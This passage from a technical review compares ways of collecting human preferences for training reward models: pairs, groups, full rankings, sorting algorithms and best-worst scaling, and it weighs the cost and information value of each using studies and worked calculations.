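The number of preferences also depends on how the software counts them. After a choice between groups of m and n clips, the system draws as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group and records each pair as a preference, so one choice between two groups of eight becomes eight preferences. The participants may well have made fewer decisions with the groups than with the pairs, even though they produced more preferences. An earlier system by Zhang and colleagues recorded all m × n pairs, which would have given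 64 preferences for the same choice. Kompatscher and colleagues tried this too, but the robots often got stuck with poor behaviour.

If someone carefully sorts clips into a good group and a bad group, we can infer that they prefer every clip in the good group to every clip in the bad one. We would need to know how carefully the participants checked each clip to say how many of these extra preferences are worth having.

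The lower error rate is similarly ambiguous. People could choose which groups to compare, and a group of robots that are hopping is easy to tell from a group that have fallen over. The pairwise interface selected the pairs automatically and favoured those for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain. Participants may have made fewer mistakes when comparing groups because those comparisons were easier.

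Kompatscher and colleagues also used the interface to teach three robots new behaviours, which gives a rough idea of its speed. They collected 601 preferences in 35 minutes, 616 in 40 minutes and 1,032 in 34 minutes, or between 15 and 30 a minute. In earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, a person answered 900 ordinary pairwise questions about a backflip in less than an hour, or at least 15 a minute. The tasks and people differed, so this isn't a fair comparison, but two of the three demonstrations were barely faster than simple pairs.

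The participants rated the group interface as more efficient and useful, but less easy to use. One could make more comparisons at once with it, but called it "more cognitively demanding". This participant's group session had the best result in the study, and their pairwise session had the second-best result of all the pairwise sessions. On average, robots trained with groups collected 60.9% more reward than those trained with pairs, but with ten participants the difference wasn't statistically significant.

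#### Where the 69% gain comes from

Kompatscher and colleagues also report that their approach increased the reward collected by trained robots by 69.34%. This figure comes from a simulation of six tasks, with five runs for each format and no human participants.

Simulated users who chose their own groups produced 690 preferences on average, and those who judged pairs produced 400. When Kompatscher and colleagues allowed every format the same number of preferences, the advantage of self-chosen groups over pairs shrank and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078). Simulated users who compared groups chosen by the system did significantly worse than those who judged pairs. The benefit of comparing groups therefore came from producing more preferences and choosing good comparisons, not from making each preference more valuable.

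The simulated users had two advantages over real people. They selected groups using the true average reward of the clips, which a person can only guess. They also judged each group by adding a separate random error to every clip and averaging the results, so errors largely cancelled out in a large group. A person would have to watch and assess every clip to get the same benefit, and the simulation didn't account for that time.

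### Long prompts

The length of the prompt can matter more than the number of responses. Before judging anything, an annotator has to read the prompt, and a larger set spreads this cost over more responses. If the prompt takes P seconds to read and each response takes R seconds, the time ratio is

t = (P + K × R) / (P + 2R).

Suppose a user pastes in a long report and asks for a summary. The annotator needs 150 seconds to read the report and 25 seconds for each summary. Comparing a pair then takes 200 seconds and ranking four takes 250, so t is only 1.25. The ranking is the better use of time as long as s is above 0.57, so the 75% accuracy in the earlier example could fall to 65% before the ranking lost its advantage. For nine summaries, t is 1.9 and the break-even s is 0.39 (own calculation).

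A prompt asking why the sky is blue takes perhaps three seconds to read. At 25 seconds per response, t is 1.94 for a ranking of four, and the break-even s is 0.71, almost the same as with no prompt.

A developer can get much of this saving without rankings by showing an annotator several pairs from the same prompt in a row. The annotator could read the report once and then compare summary A with B and C with D, which would take the same 250 seconds as ranking four summaries. The ranking would be worth 3.8 pairs instead of two, so the break-even s would return to 0.72. An analysis that assumes the annotator rereads a long prompt for every pair therefore exaggerates the case for rankings.

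Ou and colleagues' participants had a similar arrangement, since they judged several rounds of summaries of the same article and probably read it properly only once. Their times fit a fixed period of roughly 13 seconds per screen plus 13 seconds per summary. For photographs, the same calculation gives a negative fixed time, which is impossible (own calculation). The time for photographs must have grown faster than the number of options, so the formula for t would underestimate how long rankings take on tasks where people spend most of their time comparing instead of reading.

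A long prompt also helps less if the annotator has to check each response for mistakes. If checking takes five minutes per summary, R rises to 325 seconds. A pair then takes 800 seconds and a ranking of four takes 1,450, so t rises back to 1.8 and the break-even s to 0.69 (own calculation). The same happens when annotators go back to the report to verify each claim, because they then reread part of the prompt for every response.

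## The cost of putting many items in order

A developer may have more items to order than fit on one screen, such as 100 versions of a chatbot or 50 candidate responses to one prompt. Judging every pair of n items takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for 10 items and 4,950 for 100. At ten seconds each, 4,950 comparisons would take one annotator almost 14 hours. Sorting methods avoid most of this work by assuming that preferences are transitive, so an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C doesn't have to compare A with C.

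### Sorting without mistakes

Merge sort is one of the simplest of these methods. Suppose four responses to the question about the blue sky arrive in the order D, B, C, A, and their order from best to worst is A, B, C, D. The annotator first compares D with B and C with A, which gives two sorted lists, one with B above D and the other with A above C. To merge the lists, the annotator compares the top response in each, B and A. A wins and is ranked first. B then beats C and is ranked second, and C beats D, which leaves D last. This takes five comparisons instead of the six needed to compare every pair, because the annotator never has to compare A with D.

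Sorting saves more comparisons as the list gets longer. Merge sort orders eight responses in at most 17 comparisons, up to five to sort each half and up to seven to merge the halves, while judging every pair takes 28.

No method can do much better than merge sort. Ten items have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and each answer divides the remaining orders into two groups. In the worst case the larger group remains, so an answer can't be relied on to rule out more than half. Reaching a single order therefore takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, rounded up, which is 22 for 10 items and 525 for 100. The last column of the table shows the most comparisons merge sort can take (own calculation).

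| Items | All pairs | Lower limit for sorting | Merge sort, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 25 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 215 | 237 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 573 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,530 | 8,977 |

### What one wrong answer does

Sorting saves comparisons by treating every answer as correct, so one mistake can affect items that the annotator never compared. For example, quicksort, another common method, picks a random item, called the pivot, and the annotator compares every other item with it. The method then sorts the items above and below the pivot as two separate lists.

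Suppose there are eight responses, from A (the best) to H (the worst), and the pivot is D. If the annotator mistakenly prefers H to D, H goes into the upper list with A, B and C, and the annotator never compares it with E, F or G. Even if every other answer is right, the final order is A, B, C, H, D, E, F, G. H is four places too high, and D, E, F and G are each one place too low, so the total displacement is eight places. If the annotator had judged all 28 pairs and made only this mistake, ranking the responses by their number of wins would have tied D with E and G with H, and changed nothing else.

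Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, proved that the damage is at most twice the sum, over all wrong answers, of how many places apart the two items really are. In the example, D and H are four places apart, so the limit is eight, and the mistake reaches it. Such large mistakes are rare if people follow the Bradley-Terry model. If neighbouring responses differ by one point in score, annotators prefer H to D only 1.8% of the time. They prefer E to D 27% of the time, but that mistake only swaps two neighbours.

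Maystre and Grossglauser also use a theorem by Ailon. If the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, Quicksort puts A above B exactly as often as people would prefer A in a direct comparison, even in the runs where nobody compares the two. A Quicksort of 100 items takes about 650 comparisons on average (own calculation), and the list gets as many pairs right, on average, as a separate answer for each of the 4,950 pairs would. The 4,950 answers are still more useful, because a developer can combine them so that the errors partly cancel out.

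### What repeating comparisons can and can't fix

In *Noisy sorting without resampling* (2007), Braverman and Mossel studied how well an order can be recovered from such answers. They assumed that each answer is correct with at least some fixed probability above one half, that errors are independent, and that nobody judges the same pair twice. They looked for the order that contradicts the fewest answers, the same criterion Slater used to measure inconsistency.

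With high probability, the total displacement of this order is at most proportional to n, so the average item is off by a bounded number of places, however long the list. The most misplaced item is off by at most a constant multiple of log n places. On the order of n log n well-chosen comparisons are enough to achieve this. The exact order cannot be recovered, because each pair of neighbours has only one answer and some of those answers will be wrong.

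The result is mainly of theoretical interest, because the guaranteed computing time grows as n raised to a power proportional to 1/γ⁴, where γ is the amount by which accuracy exceeds one half. For annotators who are right 75% of the time, γ is 0.25 and 1/γ⁴ is 256.

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on how the pairs are chosen. Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, analysed a method that sorts n items using N randomly chosen pairs. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, they could guarantee that no item is more than n²/N places from its correct position. If N is about n log n, this guarantee is useless because it allows an item to be anywhere in the list. Reducing the error to a few places takes closer to n² random comparisons.

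If people can judge the same pair more than once, it is possible to find the exact order. Braverman and Mossel point out that an ordinary sort of n items is enough if annotators repeat each comparison a number of times proportional to log n. If annotators are right 90% of the time on every pair, a merge sort of 100 items with one answer per comparison would almost certainly contain mistakes. With 15 answers per comparison and a majority vote, the whole order would be right at least 98% of the time, but this could take 8,595 judgements, far more than judging every pair once (own calculation). The repeats have to be independent, so they should come from different people, or from the same person after they have forgotten their first answer.

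### Why neighbours use up the budget

In practice, accuracy falls as items get closer in quality, rather than staying at 90%. Sorting requires these hard comparisons, because if two items are next to each other in the true order, no other comparisons can show which is better. The annotator has to compare them directly.

Suppose 100 responses have evenly spaced scores between 0 and about 5, so that neighbours differ by 0.05. Annotators will prefer the better of two neighbours only 51.2% of the time. It would take about 4,300 judgements of that pair for the majority to be right 95% of the time, compared with 11 for two responses one point apart (own calculation). Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed. Real scores aren't evenly spaced, so some neighbours are even closer and need more judgements. In the model that Maystre and Grossglauser used, the smallest gap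 among n items is on average about 1/n of the typical gap between neighbours.

Uncertainty sampling spends most of the budget on the pairs whose order is least certain. When Maystre and Grossglauser tested it on preferences for 100 kinds of sushi, it gradually fell behind the other methods as the budget grew, because it kept returning to a few pairs that were almost impossible to separate. For 6,120 animated images, they tried a version that needed less computation and compared each image with its two closest neighbours. After a million comparisons, the resulting ranking had more than five times the displacement of one built from random pairs. One likely reason is that comparing neighbours gives little information about whether both are in the right part of the list.

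Their own method is simple and worked better. It sorts the items repeatedly until the budget runs out, discards the sorted lists, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the pairwise answers collected. Repeated sorts compare both items close in rank and items far apart, and fitting a model avoids relying on any single answer. On the sushi data, after about 1,000 comparisons, it did as well as elaborate statistical methods that took hours to choose 10,000 pairs. On the animated images, repeated merge sorts needed about half as many comparisons as random pairs to reach the same accuracy.

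Both tests used answers derived from existing data instead of asking people each question as the sort produced it. The sushi answers came from 5,000 people who had each ranked ten kinds, and the answers about the animated images came from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to real votes.

### Sorting with people

In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022) had two technicians order 50 brain scans by how badly the patient's movement had blurred them. Each technician judged all 1,225 pairs, and also sorted the scans by judging only the pairs that the TimSort algorithm required. The sorts took 206 and 211 comparisons.

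Sorting reduced the time by less than it reduced the number of comparisons. One technician took 25.1 minutes to compare all pairs and 10.6 minutes to sort, so 83% fewer comparisons took 58% less time. Each comparison took 3.2 seconds in the sort and 1.2 seconds when comparing all pairs. Jang and colleagues suggest that people rushed when they faced 1,225 comparisons. The sort may also have contained a larger share of close pairs, which take longer to judge.

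The two technicians agreed slightly better after sorting (an intraclass correlation of 0.77, against 0.71 for all pairs), but sorting may not have made them more reliable. Both comparison counts are below 215, the lower limit for 50 items. The counts for 30 scans (105, against a limit of 108) and 70 scans (310, against 333) are also too low. A sort can use fewer comparisons than the limit when the items arrive partly in order or when many of them are tied, and the technicians were allowed to answer "no difference". TimSort leaves tied items in the order in which they arrived, and both technicians apparently started from the same order. Tied scans could therefore end up in the same order for both, even though neither technician had ranked one above the other. Jang and colleagues removed this effect from the other methods by reshuffling the scans, but did not remove it from the sort.

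For short lists, judging every pair is practical, and people seem to like the resulting ranking. Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, asked 600 online workers to judge ten famous paintings by comparing all 45 pairs, by rating each painting from one to five stars, and by giving each painting any whole number they liked (magnitude estimation). The workers then saw the three resulting rankings without labels and chose the one that best matched their taste. Excluding ties, 243 chose the ranking from pairs, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from magnitudes.

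Workers tended to favour whichever method they had used last, but the pairwise ranking was the most popular in all six orders of the methods. It was based on 45 answers instead of ten, and the star ratings inevitably left ties, so the preference may reflect the extra detail rather than better judgement. The 45 comparisons took the longest in total, although each one was quick. Checco and Demartini estimated that using a sorting algorithm to choose the pairs would bring the time down to about that of the other methods, but they didn't test whether people would like the shorter version as much.

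A developer can also leave out some pairs at random. The experts in the study by Zhao and colleagues judged only half of the possible pairs of paintings. To check that this was enough, the researchers had a vision-language model judge all 1,225 pairs in each category. Scores from half of the model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.986 with scores from all of them. This correlation is slightly inflated because the full set included the same half, and an expert's errors may differ from a model's.

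### Ranking overlapping sets

Instead of comparing pairs, annotators can rank overlapping sets of K items. A ranking of five items implies the order of ten pairs. Covering all 4,950 pairs of 100 items takes at least 500 screens of five, slightly more than the 495 that dividing by ten suggests. Each item must appear with 99 others, four at a time, so it needs at least 25 screens, and 100 × 25 / 5 = 500 (own calculation).

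Marcus and colleagues (2011), in *Human-powered Sorts and Joins*, tested this approach on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers ordered 40 squares by size in groups of 5, 10 or 20, and at least five workers judged each pair. The squares were 20 to 137 pixels wide, in steps of three pixels. Groups of 5 and 10 both produced a perfect combined order, but the work took 0.3 hours with groups of 5 and more than an hour with groups of 10. With groups of 20, so few workers accepted the task that the researchers gave up after several hours.

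The experiment shows that workers can rank ten simple shapes well, but it provides little evidence of how many items they are willing to rank for fair pay. Marcus and colleagues paid one cent per task regardless of size, so workers given larger groups did more work for the same money. The squares also have a correct order, as Barrett's weights do.

To test less clear orderings, Marcus and colleagues asked workers to sort 27 pictures, mostly of animals, by adult size, by how dangerous they were, and by how much they belonged on Saturn. Workers agreed less on each question than on the one before, and in repeated runs of the Saturn question they placed a rock near the beginning, in the middle and at the end. The researchers avoided Quicksort because workers' answers often formed cycles, and they had found its results unpredictable when that happened. Their experience doesn't contradict the results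 for repeated sorting, because those results assume that everyone's answers reflect a single set of scores.

They also found a way to order the squares with fewer screens. Covering every pair in groups of five took 78 screens by their count. Rating each square on a seven-point scale took only eight, but the resulting order had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 with the correct one. They then started from the ratings and had workers rank five neighbouring squares at a time, moving six places along the list after each screen. Tau passed 0.95 in fewer than 30 extra screens and reached 1 in about half the screens that full coverage needed. Moving five places at a time worked badly because five divides 40 evenly, so every pass produced the same groups.

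#### Linking the sets

Annotators don't need to compare every pair if the aim is to estimate scores. Suppose one set contains A, B, C and D, and another contains D, E, F and G. Nobody compares A with E, but both are compared with D, so a Plackett-Luce model can estimate the gap between A and E by adding the gap from A to D and the gap from D to E. If A and E both rank above D, a single ranking of each set doesn't show which of them is better, but scores fitted to repeated rankings can show by how much each tends to beat D.

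Twenty-five sets of five can link 100 items if each new set shares one item with the sets before it. The way the sets overlap greatly affects how precisely items in different sets can be compared. If the sets form a chain, each sharing an item only with the next, comparing an item in the first set with one in the last means adding up 25 estimated gaps. For equally good items, the variance of the total is 25 times the variance for two items in the same set. If all 25 sets share the same item, the variance is only twice that for two items in the same set (own calculation), but every comparison between sets then depends on how people judge the shared item.

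Shuffling is usually a safer way to link the sets. A developer can shuffle the 100 items, deal them into 20 sets of five, and repeat this as often as the budget allows. Five rounds make 100 screens, and every item appears five times. The standard error of the difference between two items' scores is then about 0.85 at best, compared with about 0.38 for 500 screens that cover every pair evenly (own calculation, for equally good items). The error falls inversely with the square root of the number of screens, with no extra drop once every pair is covered. With 100 screens, a developer can tell good responses from poor ones but can't put the middle of the list in order.

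*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) describes several ways to cut the cost of comparing texts for bias, including ranking them in small overlapping groups. It relies on simulated annotators and counts ranking a whole group as one unit of cost, the same as comparing a single pair, which favours large groups.

### Choosing the most informative sets

When items have known features, a developer can work out in advance which sets will reveal the most. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) assumed, as Zhu and colleagues did, that scores are weighted sums of these features. They chose the prompts whose responses would let them estimate the weights most precisely. Suppose the responses differ only in length for 1,999 of 2,000 prompts, and in accuracy for the last one. Choosing prompts at random would almost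 never show how much people care about accuracy, so the method would use the last prompt much more often than random selection would.

They tested it on 2,000 prompts from Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot responses, with five responses for each prompt. Their method needed 150 rankings to reach the accuracy that its closest competitor reached with 500. On pairs from an Anthropic dataset, it needed 300 comparisons instead of 1,000. On artificial data, it needed about 60 rankings of four items instead of 100.

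*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to choosing which K items to show from a long list. For 100 answers, there are 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 possible sets of three and about 17 trillion sets of ten. These are too many to check, so the program checks a random sample of sets at each step and adds the best one it finds. The chosen sets led to more accurate rankings than random sets in every test.

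Larger sets also did better in these tests, but that doesn't show that people should rank more items at a time. Thekumparampil and colleagues compared the same number of rankings at each size and did not account for the extra time larger sets take. In both studies the answers came from a Plackett-Luce model or, in one experiment, from existing rankings treated as free of error, so the results don't reflect annotators becoming tired or careless. The features were also small, fixed summaries of each text. A real reward model learns its own features, so the best sets may change during training.

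Both methods choose all the sets before anyone answers. This is convenient when hundreds of annotators work at once, and Mukherjee and colleagues found no benefit from a more adaptive version for pairs. Other systems use the answers as they arrive. *K-Sort Arena* (2024) ranks image and video generators by showing people the work of several at once, and uses earlier votes to decide which generators to compare next. *Beyond Labels* (2026) uses a similar idea to teach a program which words are positive or negative, picking the set of words for which the annotator's expected answer would be most informative.

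### When the full order isn't the goal

Finding only the best item takes far fewer comparisons than sorting. If nobody makes mistakes, a knockout tournament among 100 items takes 99 comparisons, because every item except the winner has to lose once. Sorting them takes at least 525. With human error, the best item has to survive up to seven rounds. If it wins each comparison 90% of the time, it wins all seven only 48% of the time. Taking the majority of five judgements in every match raises this to 94%, for 495 judgements in total (own calculation). If the second-best item is nearly as good as the best, choosing it by mistake does little harm.

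*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents a method for finding the best k items in a large pool on a limited budget. The method starts mostly with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which quickly rule out weak items, and gradually moves to pairwise comparisons of items near the cutoff. Goldberger and Rudi argue that the obvious rule of choosing the judgement most likely to improve the selection right away works badly until the last few steps, because it assigns no value to a judgement that can't change the selection by itself, even if it would show which comparisons to make next. In simulations their method outperformed the few existing alternatives, but they did not test it with people.

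The method also measures each error by the quality lost, so swapping two nearly equal items at the cutoff matters much less than leaving out an excellent one. In a full order, both count as errors of position, and most of the effort of sorting goes into avoiding swaps between nearly equal items, which matter least.

A full order is even less useful for training a reward model. Developers usually have many prompts with a few responses each, and the responses to one prompt fit on one screen. Nobody can sensibly compare an explanation of why the sky is blue with a summary of a report, so no chain of comparisons links those two prompts. The reward model links them because it applies the same learned weights to both. Developers need enough varied comparisons to estimate those weights, and the roughly 4,300 judgements needed to order two nearly identical responses could instead cover 4,300 different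 prompts.

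## Asking only for the best, or for the best and the worst

An annotator who sees four explanations of why the sky is blue, A to D, could name only the best, the best two in order, or the best and the worst, instead of ranking all four. If they pick A as the best, we learn that A beats B, C and D, but nothing about the order of the other three. If they also name D as the worst, we learn that B and C beat D, and only the order of B and C remains unknown.

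Choosing the best of K responses determines the order of K − 1 pairs, and choosing the worst determines another K − 2. The two choices together determine 2K − 3 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is five of six for four responses and seven of ten for five. The share falls quickly in larger sets because the number of pairs among the middle responses grows with the square of K.

The table compares these answers with a full ranking, for equally good responses and an annotator who follows the Plackett-Luce model (own calculation).

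| Responses shown | Pairs fixed by best and worst | Share of all pairs | Best only, worth in separate pairs | Best and worst, worth in separate pairs | Full ranking, worth in separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 83% | 1.50 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| 5 | 7 | 70% | 1.60 | 4.73 | 5.43 |
| 7 | 11 | 52% | 1.71 | 6.76 | 8.81 |
| 9 | 15 | 42% | 1.78 | 8.52 | 12.34 |

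### Why the best alone tells so little

Choosing the best of K responses is the first step in ranking them, so it gives as much information as comparing 2(1 − 1/K) separate pairs. This is 1.5 pairs for four responses and stays below 2 for any K. An annotator who reads four responses could instead compare A with B and C with D, which gives two pairs for the same amount of reading.

However, the ceiling of 2 depends on the Gumbel errors in the Plackett-Luce model. With normal errors, lucky winners are rarer, and picking the best of four is worth 2.2 pairs, slightly more than judging the four as two pairs. Picking the best of nine is worth 3.9 pairs, which is still less than judging four and a half pairs (own calculation).

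Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, reached a similar result from a different starting point. They asked how many screens it takes to find a near-best item among n, when a program chooses each set of K items after seeing the earlier answers. An item is near-best if its chance of beating the true best item is above 1/2 − ε, and the program must find one with probability at least 1 − δ. If people name only the winner, the number of screens needed in the hardest cases is at least proportional to

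(n/ε²) ln(1/δ),

which doesn't depend on K. A larger set tests more items at once, but a good item also has more rivals and wins less often. According to Saha and Gopalan, the two effects cancel.

One of their methods keeps a current favourite and shows it with K − 1 new items, repeating the same set a number of times proportional to K. If a new item clearly beats the favourite, it replaces it, and the program moves on to the next K − 1 items. Larger sets require fewer rounds but more repeats in each, so the total number of screens is roughly proportional to K/(K − 1). Pairs therefore need about 1.6 times as many screens as sets of five (own calculation), which matches the value of 1.60 in the table.

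#### Naming several in order

Saha and Gopalan proved that the minimum number of screens falls by a factor of m if people name the best m items in order instead of only the best one. Their methods come within a logarithmic factor of that minimum. The table's measure is consistent with this for small m. In a set of nine, naming the best item is worth 1.8 pairs, the best two in order 3.5 and the best three 5.2 (own calculation). *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reports the same pattern for approximately ordering all n items. Larger sets do not improve the order of growth if people name only the winner, but naming m items in order cuts the number of screens by a factor of m.

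Jang, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of M-wise Data for Top-K Ranking*, studied full rankings of randomly chosen sets, where earlier answers don't affect which sets people see. They wanted to identify exactly which items belong in a top group. They assumed the Plackett-Luce model and a fixed range of scores, and found that the number of rankings needed is proportional to

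n log n / (MΔ²).

Here M is the number of items in each ranking, and Δ is the difference in weight between the last item in the top group and the first item outside it, divided by the largest weight. Doubling M halves the number of rankings needed. When only the winner of each set is collected, *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) shows that the number of sets needed for the same goal scales with 1 + 1/M, so it levels off as sets grow.

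Jang, Kim and colleagues achieved their result using only M pairs from each ranking of M items. They arranged the items in a random circle and used each pair of neighbours. Four responses, for example, might give the pairs A–C, C–B, B–D and D–A. Because the circle doesn't depend on the annotator's ranking, this method doesn't bias the scores, as using only neighbours in the ranking would.

All these results are measured in screens, which can understate how much reading large sets require. If rankings of eight need a quarter as many screens as pairs, people still read the same number of responses in total. If people name only the best of eight and the number of screens barely falls, they read about four times as many responses as they would with pairs.

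#### When one item stands out

Larger sets can save more comparisons when the best item is easy to find. *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking* (2017) shows that asking only for the winner from sets of up to l items improves substantially on pairs only when n/l is the largest term in the number of comparisons needed, where n is the total number of items. In easy cases, most comparisons are needed just to include every item once, and larger sets do this in fewer comparisons.

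In the earlier example of a knockout tournament among 100 responses, using pairs takes 99 screens, and a response that wins each comparison 90% of the time wins the tournament 48% of the time. Using sets of four takes 34 screens. If the other responses are equal to one another in quality, the best one wins a set of four 75% of the time under Plackett-Luce, and wins the tournament, which has three rounds of four and a final pair, 38% of the time. If three annotators judge every set and the most popular choice wins, the best response wins the tournament 65% of the time in 102 screens (own calculation). This is better than 99 single comparisons, but the annotators read about 400 responses instead of 198.

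### The best of four continuations

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose only the best of four continuations of a book passage, or of four summaries of a news article or Reddit post. They showed four options at a time so that an annotator had to read and understand the prompt only once for all of them. They had also tried asking for numerical scores, but found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently.

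The reward model was trained to give the chosen text a high probability of winning. This probability is only the first fraction in the Plackett-Luce formula, so the model learned nothing directly about the order of the three losers.

If reading time is proportional to length, choosing the best of four responses provides more information per minute than comparing a pair from a new prompt only when the prompt is more than twice as long as a response (own calculation, with Gumbel errors). The book passages were 32 to 64 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word, and the continuations were up to 24, which is roughly the break-even point. The articles and posts were up to 500 tokens long and the summaries up to 75. At those lengths, a set of four takes only 1.23 times as long as a pair and provides as much information as 1.5 pairs.

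Two pairs from the same prompt would have saved as much reading as the format Ziegler and colleagues chose. The pairs would have been more informative with Gumbel errors but slightly less informative with normal errors, so their choice may not have been wasteful.

Different people often chose different texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on sentiment and on summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired annotators 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on the summaries. These figures are lower than they would be for choices between two texts. An annotator who follows Plackett-Luce with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would pick the same best response twice 48% of the time, but would repeat a choice between two of the responses 72% of the time on average (own calculation). Still, 38% is low, and Ziegler and colleagues say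 the disagreement made it harder to check the annotators' work.

For the book passages, 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The summaries went less well, because after 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators still preferred its summaries to those written by people, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the annotators had used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Showing four summaries at once might encourage such shortcuts, but there was no pairwise version to compare. The researchers attributed the problem partly to collecting judgements while the model was training, which delayed the detection of poor work, and planned to collect them in batches instead. For InstructGPT, OpenAI later switched to full rankings.

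### What the worst adds

Naming the worst of four responses as well as the best gives about as much information as 3.6 pairwise comparisons, up from 1.5 for the best alone. Ordering the two middle responses would add only a quarter of a comparison. If errors are normally distributed, the best and worst are equivalent to 3.3 comparisons and a full ranking to 3.6. In either case, naming only the best and worst keeps more than 90% of the information in a full ranking (own calculation), and the share is even larger if annotators are careless about the middle places.

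The value of an answer doesn't depend only on how many pairs it puts in order. Naming the best two of four items in order also settles five of the six pairs, but it is worth only 2.8 pairs with Gumbel errors and 3.2 with normal errors (own calculation).

The figure of 3.6 is also based on the assumption that the annotator forms one impression of each response and reports the highest and the lowest. They might instead pick the best, then form new impressions of the other three and pick the worst. In that case, if both choices follow a logistic model, the answer is worth 2.8 pairs (own calculation).

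Under the single-impression assumption, asking for the best and worst of four responses instead of a full ranking is worthwhile if it saves more than about 7% of the time. In Ou and colleagues' experiment, where people took 67 seconds to rank four summaries, that would be between four and five seconds. For nine responses, it would have to save 31% (own calculation). Nobody seems to have compared how long the two formats take on chatbot responses.

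#### Scores from counting

Researchers call this format best-worst scaling, and often turn the answers into scores by counting:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown.

If people see a response in eight sets and choose it as best three times and as worst once, its score is (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25. Scores range from −1, for a response that people always choose as worst, to 1, for one they always choose as best.

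If annotators follow Plackett-Luce with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and always see the four responses together, the counting scores of A, B, C and D average 0.64, 0.19, −0.16 and −0.67 (own calculation). The order is right, and the gaps are roughly even, like those between the original scores.

Counting ignores the quality of the other responses in each set, though. C would score much higher if people always saw it with three responses as bad as D. A Plackett-Luce model can correct for this, while counting relies on each item appearing with a varied mix of others. The usual advice for sets of four is to use 1.5 to 2 times as many sets as there are items. With 100 responses and 200 sets, each response appears in eight sets.

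### Best-worst scaling against ratings

The best-known test of the method, *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), compared it with ratings. Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. About half were single words, and the rest were short phrases such as "nothing wrong". Twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms, picking the most positive and the most negative. Each method therefore used about 64,000 annotations.

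Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured split-half reliability as the correlation between the two halves' rankings, averaged over 100 random splits. It was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations.

The gap was much larger for difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negation, the reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. Individual workers also used the rating scale inconsistently. When they rated 180 of the terms a second time, minutes to days later, they gave a different number in 37% of cases, and in those cases the two ratings differed by 1.27 points on average. There was no such retest for best-worst scaling.

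The two methods cost the same only if cost is measured by the number of annotations. One rating covers one term, while for one best-worst annotation a worker reads four terms and gives two answers. To reach a reliability of 0.95, ratings needed ten annotations per term and best-worst scaling needed three. Workers therefore read 12 terms for the three best-worst annotations, compared with ten for the ratings. Best-worst scaling is cheaper only if a set of four takes less than about 3.3 times as long as a rating (own calculation). Kiritchenko and Mohammad left the question of mental effort open.

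The split may also make best-worst scaling look more reliable than it is. The researchers divided the ten answers to each set, so both halves contained the same sets. A term that happened to be grouped with low-ranking terms would score too high in both halves, and this shared error would increase the agreement between them.

The experiment did not include paired comparisons, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad set aside because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of items. This is a poor argument for best-worst scaling, because neither sorting nor fitting a model requires comparing every pair. *You are an expert annotator* (2024), on judging the intensity of emotions in text, also describes paired comparison as comparing every text with every other.

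### Tests against pairs

Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024) compared ratings, pairwise comparisons and best-worst scaling more directly in *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, reusing recordings from a 2013 speech synthesis competition. They looked at the pattern of results, how fast listeners were and which format they preferred, and concluded that all three formats were broadly equally valid. Ratings weren't necessarily the fastest or easiest, and listeners seemed to like best-worst scaling less, which the researchers thought offset its theoretical advantages.

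This is evidence against a large difference in validity between pairs and best-worst scaling, but there was no full ranking. Listeners also can't skim four recordings or see them side by side, so they have to remember more or replay them. People may find best-worst scaling easier with short texts.

*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) lists both pairwise tests and best-worst scaling as established alternatives to ratings. Researchers choose best-worst scaling when they have many systems to score. In *An Evaluation Framework for Text-to-Speech Voice Reconstruction* (2026), Sanchez, Minixhofer and colleagues used it to compare 17 programs that try to recreate the voices of people with speech disorders. Adding the original recordings gave them 18 sources and 153 possible pairs. They played four clips per screen, covered every pair at least five times, and fitted a Plackett-Luce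 model to the answers.

One group of listeners judged which clips were easiest to understand, on 25 screens. Another judged which clips best recreated how the speaker might have sounded before the disorder, on 20 screens. After exclusions, the groups had 46 and 47 people. The first group took 19 minutes on average and the second took 22, or about 46 and 66 seconds per screen (own calculation). The harder question took more than 40% longer per screen with the same number of clips.

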